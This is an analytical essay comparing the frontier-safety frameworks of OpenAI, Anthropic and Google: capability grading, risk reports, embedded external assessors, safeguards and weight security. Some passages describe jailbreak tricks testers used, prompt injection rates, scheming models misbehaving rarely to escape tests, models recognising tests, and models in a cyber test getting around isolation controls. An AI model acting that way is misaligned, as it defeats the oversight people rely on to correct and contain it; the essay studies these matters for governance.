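OpenAI's 2023 framework gave the board and staff access to reports and decisions, but did not clearly commit the company to publishing each model's grades. A critical forum post from August 2024, also titled *GPT-4o System Card*, noted that until that day it had been unclear whether OpenAI's system card would include the scorecard.

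OpenAI based its grades for GPT-4o and o3-mini on the models before mitigation. This was enough to satisfy the release rule, because a model graded medium without safeguards already meets the limit of medium. The post-mitigation grade would have mattered only for a model graded high without safeguards, and OpenAI had stopped using post-mitigation grades by the time it had such a model.

### Why repeating the tests proves little

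Suppose a model without safeguards answers 60% of a set of questions about growing dangerous viruses. OpenAI trains it to refuse such requests, repeats the test, and the score falls to 5%. Under the 2023 method, the model's grade would probably fall too, even though it still has the same knowledge. The new score shows that the model refuses these questions as worded, but an attacker can reword them, break them into innocent-looking parts or use a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals. OpenAI reported in the same card that graded deep research medium that outside testers got past some of its refusals with role-playing, euphemisms, Morse code and deliberate misspellings.

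Attackers can also keep trying. If a safeguard blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A test that reports only the 1% average success rate would therefore understate the risk from a persistent attacker.

OpenAI faced a similar limit when it tested deep research against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page for the model to follow. Before mitigation, five kinds of text attack succeeded between 1.5% and 4% of the time. Afterwards, four of them never succeeded and the fifth succeeded 0.5% of the time. OpenAI still expected some real attacks to be more advanced than those in its test set, and accepted that some risk remained.

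Repeating a capability test can also miss safeguards that work. The 2023 framework listed restricting a model to trusted users as a potentially effective mitigation. This restriction does not change the model's answers, so its score would be the same whether ten vetted laboratories or the whole public could use it. Monitoring that leads staff to ban an account after a suspicious request would not change the score either.

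In OpenAI's defence, it had said it would look for the worst known case both before and after mitigation, and it planned independent audits of the results. If evaluators tried every jailbreak they knew, they would learn something about how well the safeguards held. But they would then be testing safeguards, while the four grades described abilities. In OpenAI's template, an imaginary model dropped from medium to low in autonomy because it could no longer chain actions together after mitigation. That makes sense if developers have removed the ability, but most safeguards only block its use.

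The method also gave OpenAI an incentive to train the model to refuse questions like those in the test, since that was the easiest way to lower a grade. Mowshowitz raised a more general version of this worry in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, writing that the framework depended on OpenAI honouring its spirit and not gaming the metrics.

In version 2, OpenAI dropped what it called "the flawed approach of re-running capability evaluations on the safeguarded model" and clarified that reducing a risk generally doesn't require reducing the model's capability. OpenAI now lists the plausible ways a harm could happen, chooses safeguards for each, and decides how to measure each safeguard and what result is good enough. It might measure refusals by how much effort testers need to find a jailbreak, and monitoring by how many harmful requests the monitors catch. The findings go into a separate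 Safeguards Report.

This is a much better way to find out whether safeguards work, but it replaced a simple release rule. Before, OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was rated medium or below after mitigation, and anyone could look up what medium meant. Now the model's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves more to judgement. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thought the practical difference was small, because under both versions OpenAI could release a model with high-risk abilities once it judged the safeguards good enough. He also doubted that the safeguards would be good enough.

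### Why low and medium went

OpenAI removed the two lower grades because they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work". Under the 2023 rules, a model could indeed move from low to medium without triggering any new requirement for security, deployment or development. The critical forum post had made the same point eight months before the change, saying that the medium thresholds "don't matter at all".

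Mowshowitz accepted much of this reasoning. He acknowledged that every model was at least low, that everyone agreed OpenAI could release medium models, and that by 2025 any decent model was at least medium. But he was sorry to lose the scale because it had helped people think about how dangerous a model was and compare it with others. He had used it himself to give the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo rough scores, where 1 meant low and 4 meant critical, including 2.1 for cybersecurity and 1.5 for persuasion. A shared scale let outsiders show exactly how much their assessments differed from OpenAI's. He also objected to the loss of the "unknown unknowns" row, since OpenAI would now add a danger to the framework only after somebody had identified it.

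Under version 2, OpenAI's reports gave readers less detail. In February 2025, OpenAI graded deep research, which ran on an early version of o3, Medium in four categories. When the company released the finished o3 under version 2, the *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reported only that the model did not reach High in any of the three remaining categories.

A warning is most useful before a model becomes dangerous, so the objection is right in principle. But the old grades would soon have stopped giving much warning. Deep research was already rated medium in every category, so the next change in any of them would have been to high. Readers can infer from a medium grade that lasts a year or more that trouble is possible, but not that it is close. A finer scale would have served them better than either the old grades or the new ones.

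### What OpenAI publishes instead

Current system cards give the model's level in each Tracked Category, followed by test results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) places the model at Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, and reports that it did not reach High in AI self-improvement. Many of the scores have an "indicative threshold", a result that OpenAI treats as a sign that a model may have reached a level.

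These scores can be more informative than the old scorecard's Medium rating, which didn't show how close a model came to the threshold on each test. On 322 questions about problems in virology experiments, GPT-6 Astra scored 56%, against a threshold of 31% based on the performance of strong human experts. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it scored 41%, below the threshold of 54%. It passed the threshold on three of the four tests for High in biology, and on none of the four that OpenAI now uses for Critical.

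Safety training can also distort a capability test. GPT-6 Astra refused some of the biology questions, so OpenAI calculated a second score that counted each refusal as a correct answer. This raised the virology result from 56% to 63%. OpenAI treats the adjusted figure as a cautious upper bound on the model's performance on the test. Under the 2023 method, the same refusals would have helped lower the model's grade after mitigation.

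However, test scores are harder to follow over time than grades. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four tests for High in biology because models may now score too well for the results to mean much, and it has already replaced two of its earlier tests for Critical. Each time a test is replaced, the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. Readers also need to know what a virology test measures to make sense of a score of 56%, but they can understand a move from low to medium without that background.

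When a model is below High, the stated level doesn't show how far below it is. GPT-6 Astra was below High in AI self-improvement in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached High eleven weeks later. The old scale would have given GPT-6.2 Sol, which fell short of High, a grade of its own. OpenAI sometimes provides more information in an announcement. In August 2026, for example, it wrote that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability. That warning was useful, but OpenAI chose when to give it, and it concerned cyber, where OpenAI's models were already at High.

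Neither Anthropic's nor Google's framework has a scale suited to a table like the old scorecard. Anthropic could mark each of its thresholds as crossed or not crossed. Google could do the same for its CCLs, with a TCL as an intermediate step for CBRN weapons. In either table, a model as weak as GPT-4o would get much the same marks as one just short of the first threshold.

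## Reports: what each company writes down, and who reads it

The grades and test scores in OpenAI's system cards come from longer, unpublished documents. OpenAI's staff write a Capabilities Report on what a model can do and, if the model crosses a threshold, a Safeguards Report on whether its protections are good enough. Anthropic assesses several models together in a Risk Report, which it publishes with redactions. Google's staff write a residual risk assessment for the company's own reviewers, and add a safety case if the model has reached a CCL.

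### OpenAI: from automated tests to a system card

OpenAI's process applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold, unless an earlier Safeguards Report addresses the risk. This includes every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, internal-only agents that substantially advance the frontier of capability, and existing models whose conditions of use change significantly. For example, if OpenAI lets customers fine-tune a model, they may be able to train away the model's refusals, so the reports written for the original release may no longer apply.

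OpenAI first runs Scalable Evaluations, automated tests that approximate the dangerous task. In biology, these cover five stages of making a weapon, from the initial idea to the weapon's release. OpenAI sets an indicative threshold for each test in advance. It aims to test a version of the model that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best available scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because users may later find better ways to draw out the model's abilities.

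Staff compile the results in the Capabilities Report, along with anything that should affect how people interpret them. They send the report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group that advises OpenAI's leadership. The SAG can conclude whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a Deep Dive. In a Deep Dive, experts might try to misuse the model, or an outside organisation might run a laboratory study.

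The SAG weighs all the evidence, so a test score alone doesn't decide a model's capability level. GPT-6 Astra missed the indicative threshold on one of the four tests for High in biology, and OpenAI still placed it at High. But if a model scores below the thresholds on the automated tests, the SAG may recommend no further action, so a danger the tests miss might never get a Deep Dive. OpenAI plans periodic deeper studies to check that the automated tests are valid, but doesn't commit to one for each model.

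If the model has crossed a threshold, the Safeguards Report should contain:

- the ways severe harm could come about in this deployment, with the safeguards and security controls that address each one
- details of how well those safeguards work
- an assessment of the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the safeguards in place
- any notable limitations of the information

OpenAI expects that most deployments may be able to reuse earlier safeguards, so many of these reports may contain little new testing.

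The framework doesn't commit OpenAI to publishing either report. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations for each Tracked Category, its reasoning for the deployment decision, and any other context that was decisive. If the model is beyond the High threshold, it also promises to include information about the safeguards. In practice, it publishes this information mainly in system cards. It may summarise or redact the results to protect safety or intellectual property, and doesn't promise to mark where it has.

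OpenAI also doesn't promise to publish its assessment of residual risk, arguably the most useful conclusion in the two reports. A test score measures the model's knowledge, but not how likely severe harm is once the safeguards are in place.

OpenAI employees can request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) calls independent assessments critical, partly because they protect against blind spots. But under the framework, OpenAI brings in outside testers only if it thinks a deployment warrants it and suitable testing is available, so it could release a model with no outside evaluation and still comply.

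### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has a new model to release. The report describes the company's models as of a coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. In July 2026, Anthropic introduced coverage dates so that staff wouldn't have to add last-minute changes to the report.

Each report covers all publicly deployed models. It also covers any internal model that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models in an earlier report. It automatically includes any internal model that Anthropic is deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

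Anthropic must publish an analysis between reports when it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater misalignment or research risks, it has 30 days from that determination to publish an analysis.

Anthropic's reports must cover more than test results. For each threat, Anthropic has to analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker protections, Anthropic's model might add little to the total danger, but Anthropic has undertaken to acknowledge the model's own risk if it is significant. It must also explain whether it has crossed any thresholds and why it believes the benefits justify the risks.

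Anthropic must then report noteworthy changes and lapses in its safeguards, missed goals from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, and decisions to use in-scope models internally that earlier reports didn't cover. It must discuss whether those decisions still look reasonable given what it has learned since. In a Risk Report, Anthropic also commits to either follow the practices it describes or report noteworthy deviations. The Preparedness Framework has no equivalent public review.

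#### What staff and the public can read

Anthropic shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version with all staff who have regular clearance. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to get the unredacted text. Anthropic said it made the change because some information was important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. The redacted version still contains more than the summary that OpenAI employees can request.

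Anthropic may redact the public version for reasons such as legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. It must disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to give a brief reason for each, though it warns that many of these reasons will be very general.

METR's review of the August 2026 Risk Report shows why access to the private version matters. The private figures let METR calculate that Anthropic was just short of its threshold for faster AI progress. Anthropic itself stated that the acceleration was less than a factor of two, which would also have been true if the factor were 1.2.

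#### When Anthropic needs an outside reviewer

Anthropic must obtain a full external review if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is significantly redacted. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is responsible for carrying out the policy, can decide that a report is significantly redacted, as can the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT).

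The August report didn't meet the first condition, because Anthropic had placed itself below the threshold. It is less clear whether a later report would. Anthropic said in November that it had met the threshold, but it based this on forecasts and its overall rate of progress, not on one particular model. The rule for compulsory review refers to models, so Anthropic might argue that it still has no highly capable model to review. The LTBT can still request a review of any report, although that review may be private.

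Anthropic's external reviewers need experience with dangerous capabilities and with the ways evaluations can mislead. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the work can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic also rules out teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on continuing to work for companies like Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) must approve the choice of reviewer.

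The reviewers receive everything except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or maintain its legal rights. They assess whether the evidence is sufficient, how strong the reasoning is, and whether the public redactions hide anything material to their disagreements. Anthropic can stop them from disclosing confidential information, but not from criticising the report or Anthropic's conduct during the review.

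The weakness of the external review is that it normally comes after the chief executive and RSO have approved the report, so for now it is mainly a public check on a decision they have already made. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and LTBT, and asks for public comments within 30 days. It wants to work towards finishing the external review before the board and LTBT do theirs.

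Anthropic also has a third party check about once a year whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. That reviewer could find a missed deadline, but wouldn't assess whether Anthropic's conclusions about risk were right.

### Google's risk assessments and safety cases

The only fixed checkpoint in Google's framework comes before the first external deployment of a new frontier model, when staff carry out a critical capability assessment of how close the model is to each CCL and TCL. Google may skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if its internal reviewers would accept the risk even if the model had reached one of the levels.

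Google first runs a lighter check on later versions of a model. It repeats the full assessment only if a version has meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance, and only if these could undermine the reasons for accepting the original model's risk. This saves work on minor updates, but Google then relies on the lighter check to detect important changes.

A model that reaches a TCL or CCL needs a residual risk assessment. At a CCL, Google adds a safety case, which it defines as "an assessable argument" that it has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level. For a model with dangerous cyber abilities, Google might argue that attackers are unlikely to get past the safeguards, that only a small group of customers has access, and that people have rarely tried to misuse similar models. Google may also take into account that another company's public model is equally capable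 and less well protected.

A safety case could look much like OpenAI's Safeguards Report, since both match possible harms with safeguards and assess the residual risk. The main difference is that a safety case has to connect the evidence in an argument that a reviewer can test step by step. A list of effective safeguards may not do this. For instance, a filter might catch nearly all harmful requests in English, but that doesn't show that attackers can't use the model if the filter misses requests in other languages.

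The safety case is read mostly inside Google. An "appropriate governance function" reviews it before release, and again if Google later makes material changes to it. Google may involve outside experts where appropriate, but the framework doesn't require external review or give ordinary employees a right to see the documents.

The framework also doesn't commit Google to publishing them. If a model that has reached a CCL poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google aims to give relevant information to the appropriate government authorities, and may consider informing other organisations. Google publishes model cards for its releases, but the framework doesn't specify what they must disclose.

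### Release dates against a calendar

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What prompts the assessment | A covered deployment | The calendar, plus certain new models | First external deployment, then material changes |
| Who receives the full document | The SAG | At least 200 employees, the board and the LTBT | An internal governance function |
| What the public receives | Results and reasoning for major deployments | A redacted Risk Report | No commitment in the framework |
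| Internal models | Significant agents that advance the frontier | Models with significantly greater misalignment or automated-research risks | High-risk uses of models at an AI research or misalignment level |
| External review | At OpenAI's discretion | Compulsory in some cases | At Google's discretion |
| Redaction | Allowed, with no duty to mark it | Allowed, with a duty to disclose it | No rule for public documents |

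A report tied to a release comes before customers can use the model, while the company can still hold the model back. Scheduled reports are better for catching risks that change between releases, for example when staff switch off a safeguard or give an internal model more access.

But six months is a long interval at the current pace. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eleven weeks after publishing the card for GPT-6 Astra, and a company on that schedule could release two more models before its next six-monthly report. Anthropic's rule on analyses between reports should cover the most important cases. Several modest improvements could each fall short of "significantly more capable", but they should eventually add up to enough to trigger the rule, because Anthropic compares new models with those whose risks it has already analysed in public.

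Under European rules, OpenAI has committed to consider at least every six months whether to update the Safety and Security Model Reports for its most capable models, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. It must also revise a report if further training changes the model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. The six-month duty is weaker than Anthropic's because OpenAI could consider an update and decide against it. It also comes from the separate compliance document, which OpenAI ties to legal thresholds for computing power. The Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on those thresholds.

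### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced that embedded assessors from four organisations would have access to some of its internal systems and records. This gives outsiders a view of training and internal use that the Preparedness Framework doesn't require.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for such access. Apollo, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, says that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face breach, because the problem arose much earlier. A misaligned model might also interfere with its successor's training before anyone outside has tested it. Many risks depend on the company's own controls, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and testing the model alone won't reveal gaps in those controls. Models may also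 recognise a test and behave differently in it.

The companies had accepted much of this argument by then. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that frontier companies committed in September to giving evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published that month, recommended that assessments be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear way to escalate concerns. OpenAI soon published its own conditions, which included time to fix problems before findings were published, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

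OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the four organisations as Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They have quite different jobs:

- Apollo is examining whether models try to subvert oversight or the alignment of their successors, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. It has also preliminarily agreed to assess OpenAI's monitors.
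- Transluce is reviewing how well OpenAI's alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception and reward hacking, in which a model games its training objective.
- Goodfire is analysing the models' internal workings to help monitor and debug training.

These assessments could reveal things that a system card would miss. Apollo, for example, will test the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. OpenAI will give Apollo selected unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data and records of behaviour flagged by OpenAI's monitors for the first stage of this work. METR can choose its own priorities within the training run and the agreed access.

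But this work is narrow and temporary. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, with "scoped rules of access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week exercise. Neither pilot is the continuous assessment that GovAI recommended.

It is also unclear how independent some of the work will be. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the extra help but thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. He also relayed a report that Goodfire had turned down a possible acquisition by OpenAI for more than $5 billion, which suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

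Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes from Apollo, Apollo will publish two reports on its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, even when that information is evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer says that a monitor was off for a week, for example, Apollo would need OpenAI's attestation or its own evidence, perhaps from system logs. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings, but readers might not know that the missing information concerned a monitor. This is a substantial limit, because people who work with a system every day often know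 about problems that nobody has recorded.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-level access after Anthropic made a similar pledge. Mowshowitz concluded that the pilot plausibly met OpenAI's commitments under an agreement called the White House Accord, but not Altman's pledge.

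That judgement seems fair, because an employee with a concern can usually ask a colleague for another document, whereas OpenAI gives each assessor the access an agreed assessment requires. Still, Apollo and METR will be able to examine training evidence directly, while a reviewer who received only a company's finished report would have to rely much more on the company's choice of evidence. The current Preparedness Framework doesn't oblige OpenAI to continue the programme after the pilots end.

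### A model that stays inside the company

Suppose a company finishes a powerful model on 1 January but doesn't release it until 1 September. Until then, only the company's staff and systems use it, including for AI research. The model can run long research projects by itself and is better at evading oversight than anything the company has released.

If the model had reached the stealth TCL or an AI research CCL, Google would need a residual risk assessment before using it for high-risk internal work, and at the CCL it would also need a safety case. Google lists automating AI research as an example of such work. But it commits to a full capability assessment only before external deployment. It says it conducts its risk management process throughout development "as appropriate", so it might test the model in January, but the framework doesn't set a date.

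If the model had instead reached only a misuse level, such as the cyber CCL, Google wouldn't have to review its deployment safeguards until it planned an external release. The framework wouldn't require Google to tell the public about the model at any point. Google would aim to inform a government authority only if the model had reached a CCL and the risk to public safety was material and unmitigated.

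OpenAI would probably have to write a Capabilities Report in January, because its framework covers significant internal agents that advance the frontier. It would add a Safeguards Report if the model crossed a threshold. But OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments", and the framework doesn't specify whether internal use can count as one. If it doesn't, the public would learn about the model from the system card on 1 September.

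OpenAI can choose to disclose more, as it did when it warned about Astra's cyber ability about two weeks before publishing the model's system card. An embedded assessor might also report on an internal model, but only if the agreed assessment covered that model and OpenAI's confidentiality terms allowed the report.

The company may soon have to write more before its models reach this stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls the full safety case an aspiration and is working on a framework to codify the practice. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described sandboxes for models during research, followed by alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use them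 internally. Better documentation would help the people deciding whether to continue training, but the public would benefit only if OpenAI also committed to publishing it.

Anthropic has the clearest deadline. If it determined on 15 January that the model posed significantly greater misalignment or automated-research risks than those it had already publicly analysed, it would have to publish an analysis by 14 February, more than six months before the release. The model would also appear in the next Risk Report if Anthropic was still using it on the coverage date.

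The next full report could come about seven months after internal use began, if Anthropic started using the model the day after one report's coverage date, published that report 30 days later and then waited the maximum six months. The 30-day rule is therefore important, but it has two gaps. It doesn't cover an internal model whose only new danger is help with biological or chemical weapons. And the 30 days begin only when Anthropic determines that the model's risks are significantly greater, but the policy sets no deadline for that determination.

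## The safeguards each framework requires

Each framework has a standard for judging, from a company's reports, whether a dangerous model's safeguards are good enough. OpenAI asks whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Anthropic asks whether a developer can make a "strong argument" that the model won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Google asks whether the remaining risk is at an "acceptable level". None of these standards is numerical, so one way to compare them is to ask what evidence would show that a company had fallen short.

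### What would count as falling short

OpenAI sets a pass mark, which it calls an efficacy threshold, for each safeguard. For example, it might require a monitor to catch 99% of harmful requests about pathogens, and testers might find that it catches 90%. The monitor would fail, but OpenAI could still decide that the overall risk is low enough, perhaps because the model refuses nearly all such requests. The framework has no threshold for overall risk, and it doesn't commit OpenAI to publishing the thresholds for individual safeguards. OpenAI promises to check any later evidence that the safeguards aren't working and to review whether they are still sufficient, but it doesn't promise to withdraw the model in the meantime.

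Anthropic's wording gives critics more specifics to challenge. For known biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic says a developer will probably need a strong argument that users can't "reliably, sustainably" get around its protections with jailbreaks. A jailbreak that worked once would barely weaken that argument, but one that worked on most questions for several weeks would undermine it.

However, Anthropic only expects to meet this standard and doesn't guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting. It does firmly promise to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. These include filters on users' requests and the model's answers, which Anthropic says will be at least as robust as its first such filters, the Constitutional Classifiers. This is probably the easiest promise about misuse to test in the three frameworks, because someone could run the same attacks against the old and new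 filters. But the promised minimum is fixed while attackers are improving, so a filter that only matched the original might stop a smaller share of attacks each year.

Google considers its safeguards adequate if the evidence suggests they have reduced the added likelihood of harm to an acceptable level. Under its principle of proportionality, a mitigation should fit the expected impact of the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". OpenAI's list of factors for the same judgement doesn't include the effect on innovation.

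A critic could show that Google had fallen short by disproving a step in its safety case, for example with evidence that attempts at misuse were much more common than Google had assumed. But a critic who accepted all of Google's facts could still disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and the framework offers no way to settle that.

The three tests could easily leave each company free to release a model or hold it back without clearly breaking its own rule. For example, expert testers might spend 200 hours finding a jailbreak that gets a model to help make a known pathogen, and the company might fix it two days later. OpenAI would compare those 200 hours with whatever threshold it had set. Anthropic would ask whether attackers could keep finding jailbreaks like this one, and Google would also consider how many people could use the model.

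### How OpenAI builds its case

OpenAI distinguishes harm by a malicious user from harm by a misaligned model. To show that it has dealt with a possible route to severe harm, it relies on one or more of the following claims.

| Threat | Claim | What OpenAI would have to show | Possible evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious user | Robustness | Users can't get the dangerous help out of the model | How much effort testers need to find a jailbreak |
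| Malicious user | Usage monitoring | OpenAI catches misuse before the harm becomes unacceptable | How many harmful requests the monitors catch, and how fast staff respond |
| Malicious user | Trust-based access | The people with access won't use it to cause severe harm | A gradual release, with checks for abuse at each stage |
| Misaligned model | Lack of autonomous capability | The model can't carry out the harm by itself | Tests of long-range autonomy |
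| Misaligned model | Value alignment | The model avoids harmful actions even without instructions | Attempts to provoke deception, and records of earlier models in use |
| Misaligned model | Instruction alignment | The model follows instructions, and those instructions rule out the harm | Large-scale use or realistic tests |
| Misaligned model | System oversight | People and AI monitors detect and stop harmful actions | Tests in which a deliberately hostile model tries to evade the monitors |
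| Misaligned model | System architecture | The model lacks the access it would need | Attempts to break through the controls |

The framework also lists safeguards that could support each claim. For robustness, OpenAI might remove dangerous material from the training data. For trust-based access, it might check customers' identities and stop banned users from opening new accounts. OpenAI calls these lists illustrative and warns against treating them as a definitive checklist, so it could leave out any item and still comply, as long as it addresses every plausible known route to severe harm.

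OpenAI can combine claims about different safeguards. For example, it trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests, added monitoring and restricted access, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that the restrictions would also hinder some legitimate security work.

Several safeguards are usually safer than one, but the benefit is smaller if they tend to fail on the same requests. Suppose that, in separate tests, a model answers 5% of harmful requests and a monitor misses 10% of harmful answers. If the failures are independent, 0.5% of harmful requests get past both. But if the disguises that work on the model also work on the monitor, the figure could be close to 5%. Separate tests won't show how often the safeguards fail together, and OpenAI's framework doesn't explicitly require testing them in combination.

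#### The weaker half of the case

The claims about misaligned models are harder to support. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical blog post from ailabwatch, argues that a model's behavior in tests can't provide strong evidence that it isn't scheming, because a scheming model might take catastrophic actions only rarely. If a model did so once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks would have about a 1% chance of catching it, but the model would be expected to do it about ten times in ten million tasks of real use.

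This objection is strongest against the two alignment claims. Oversight and system architecture are a better foundation because they can still work if the model is misaligned, but they can fail too. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that in the Hugging Face breach, models in an internal cyber test got around the controls meant to isolate them. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test, and later said that its production safeguards would have prevented the incident. That is some evidence for using several layers, but the incident also shows how much a company relies on isolation when it switches off the others.

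At High in AI self-improvement, OpenAI requires only security controls, not the protections against misuse and misalignment that it requires at High in cybersecurity. It treats this level as an early milestone by which it needs to have made significant progress on larger safety investments. Google's rule is stricter because a model at an AI research CCL must have acceptable residual risk even for high-risk internal use.

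### Which thieves each company plans for

The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, defines five security levels (SLs) for protecting model weights from theft. Each higher level protects against more capable attackers. Google uses this scale for its thresholds and has added its own level, 2+.

| Level | Attackers that the security should stop | Where the companies apply it |
| --- | --- | --- |
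| SL1 | Amateurs | Not used |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | Google's baseline for level 2+ |
| 2+ | Also insiders and well-resourced groups that don't work for a state | Google's weapons, cyber and manipulation CCLs |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders | Google's CCL for faster AI progress |
| SL4 | The most capable hacking organisations, such as those of leading states, in their routine operations | Google's CCL for full automation of AI research, and Anthropic's industry recommendations for novel weapons and automated research |
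| SL5 | The same organisations when the theft is a top priority | Not used |

Levels 2+ and 3 cover similar attackers, but level 3 should make theft harder. Google's examples for level 2+ include background checks, dedicated teams for insider risk and round-the-clock incident response. At level 3 it may add measures that stop any one person from accessing the weights on their own, and at level 4 it may isolate the weights further and strengthen its data centres. Google adopts RAND's goals for each level, but not its list of specific measures.

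Google recommends only security level 2+ for weapons because a model would most help people with low to medium resources, who probably couldn't steal it from a company with good security. For cyber, Google accepts that well-resourced states might want the model, but argues that automated defences could limit the damage and that higher security would slow innovation too much.

Anthropic made a related argument in 2025 for its decision not to require protection against sophisticated insiders under the ASL-3 security standard. It reasoned that the main danger with weapons was many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a jailbreak that worked on almost any question than from theft. It also thought that so few employees could steal a model that they didn't change the risk much.

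The problem with both arguments is that the thief and the eventual attacker may be different people. A single employee or skilled criminal group could publish the weights, and anyone with enough computing power could then run the model without safeguards. Anthropic may be right that a jailbreak is more likely, but a company can't recall published weights the way it can fix a jailbreak.

#### OpenAI's list without a level

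OpenAI doesn't use RAND's scale. It lists practices that it "will require" for models at High, including:

- strong multi-factor authentication, with access limited to what each job needs
- several overlapping barriers, such as separated networks and encrypted data
- continuous monitoring, with staff on call at all hours
- simulated attacks and regular checks by outside auditors

An auditor could check whether many of these practices exist, but would find it much harder to determine which attackers they could stop, since a small firm and a military contractor might both truthfully say they use multi-factor authentication and layered defences. OpenAI says its practices protect against external and internal adversaries. Unlike Anthropic, it doesn't exclude any type of insider, but it doesn't specify how skilled an insider its practices must be able to stop. ailabwatch wanted OpenAI to name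 the attackers it planned to withstand and those it didn't, as Anthropic had.

OpenAI's compliance document has a similar list, including encrypted weights and approval by several people for access, but again gives no RAND level. OpenAI has since tightened its research environments. In its August 2026 post, it required stronger isolation for any workload that runs code written by a model and described network controls that should prevent a single breach from opening a path to the internet. These measures are more specific than the framework's list and are mainly meant to contain the model itself. Google likewise notes that security can contain a model by stopping it from copying its own weights out of the company.

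### What binds the company and what it only recommends

Many of the most demanding safeguards in these documents are recommendations that readers can easily mistake for promises. Anthropic separates the two most clearly by setting out, for each threshold, its own plan alongside its recommendations for the whole industry.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation to the industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
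| Known weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument covering individuals and relatively small teams |
| Novel weapons | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to the likeliest routes for this threat | A strong argument covering well-resourced attackers, probably with security near SL4 |
| Misalignment | Report on models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the overall risk | A strong argument that models won't carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
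| Automated research | Run ambitious security projects, log all critical AI development and test models' alignment | Security near SL4, and controls that even the most privileged insiders can't get round |

The gap is largest for automated research. Anthropic recommends that developers limit even their own chief executive's ability to bypass the rules on internal use. It also wants them to consider that AI systems may have tampered with the evidence for their own safety, since those systems might by then be doing much of the research. Anthropic's own plan is also ambitious, and it aims for its internal testers to be better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out its plans more fully, but describes the goals in it as public goals rather than hard commitments.

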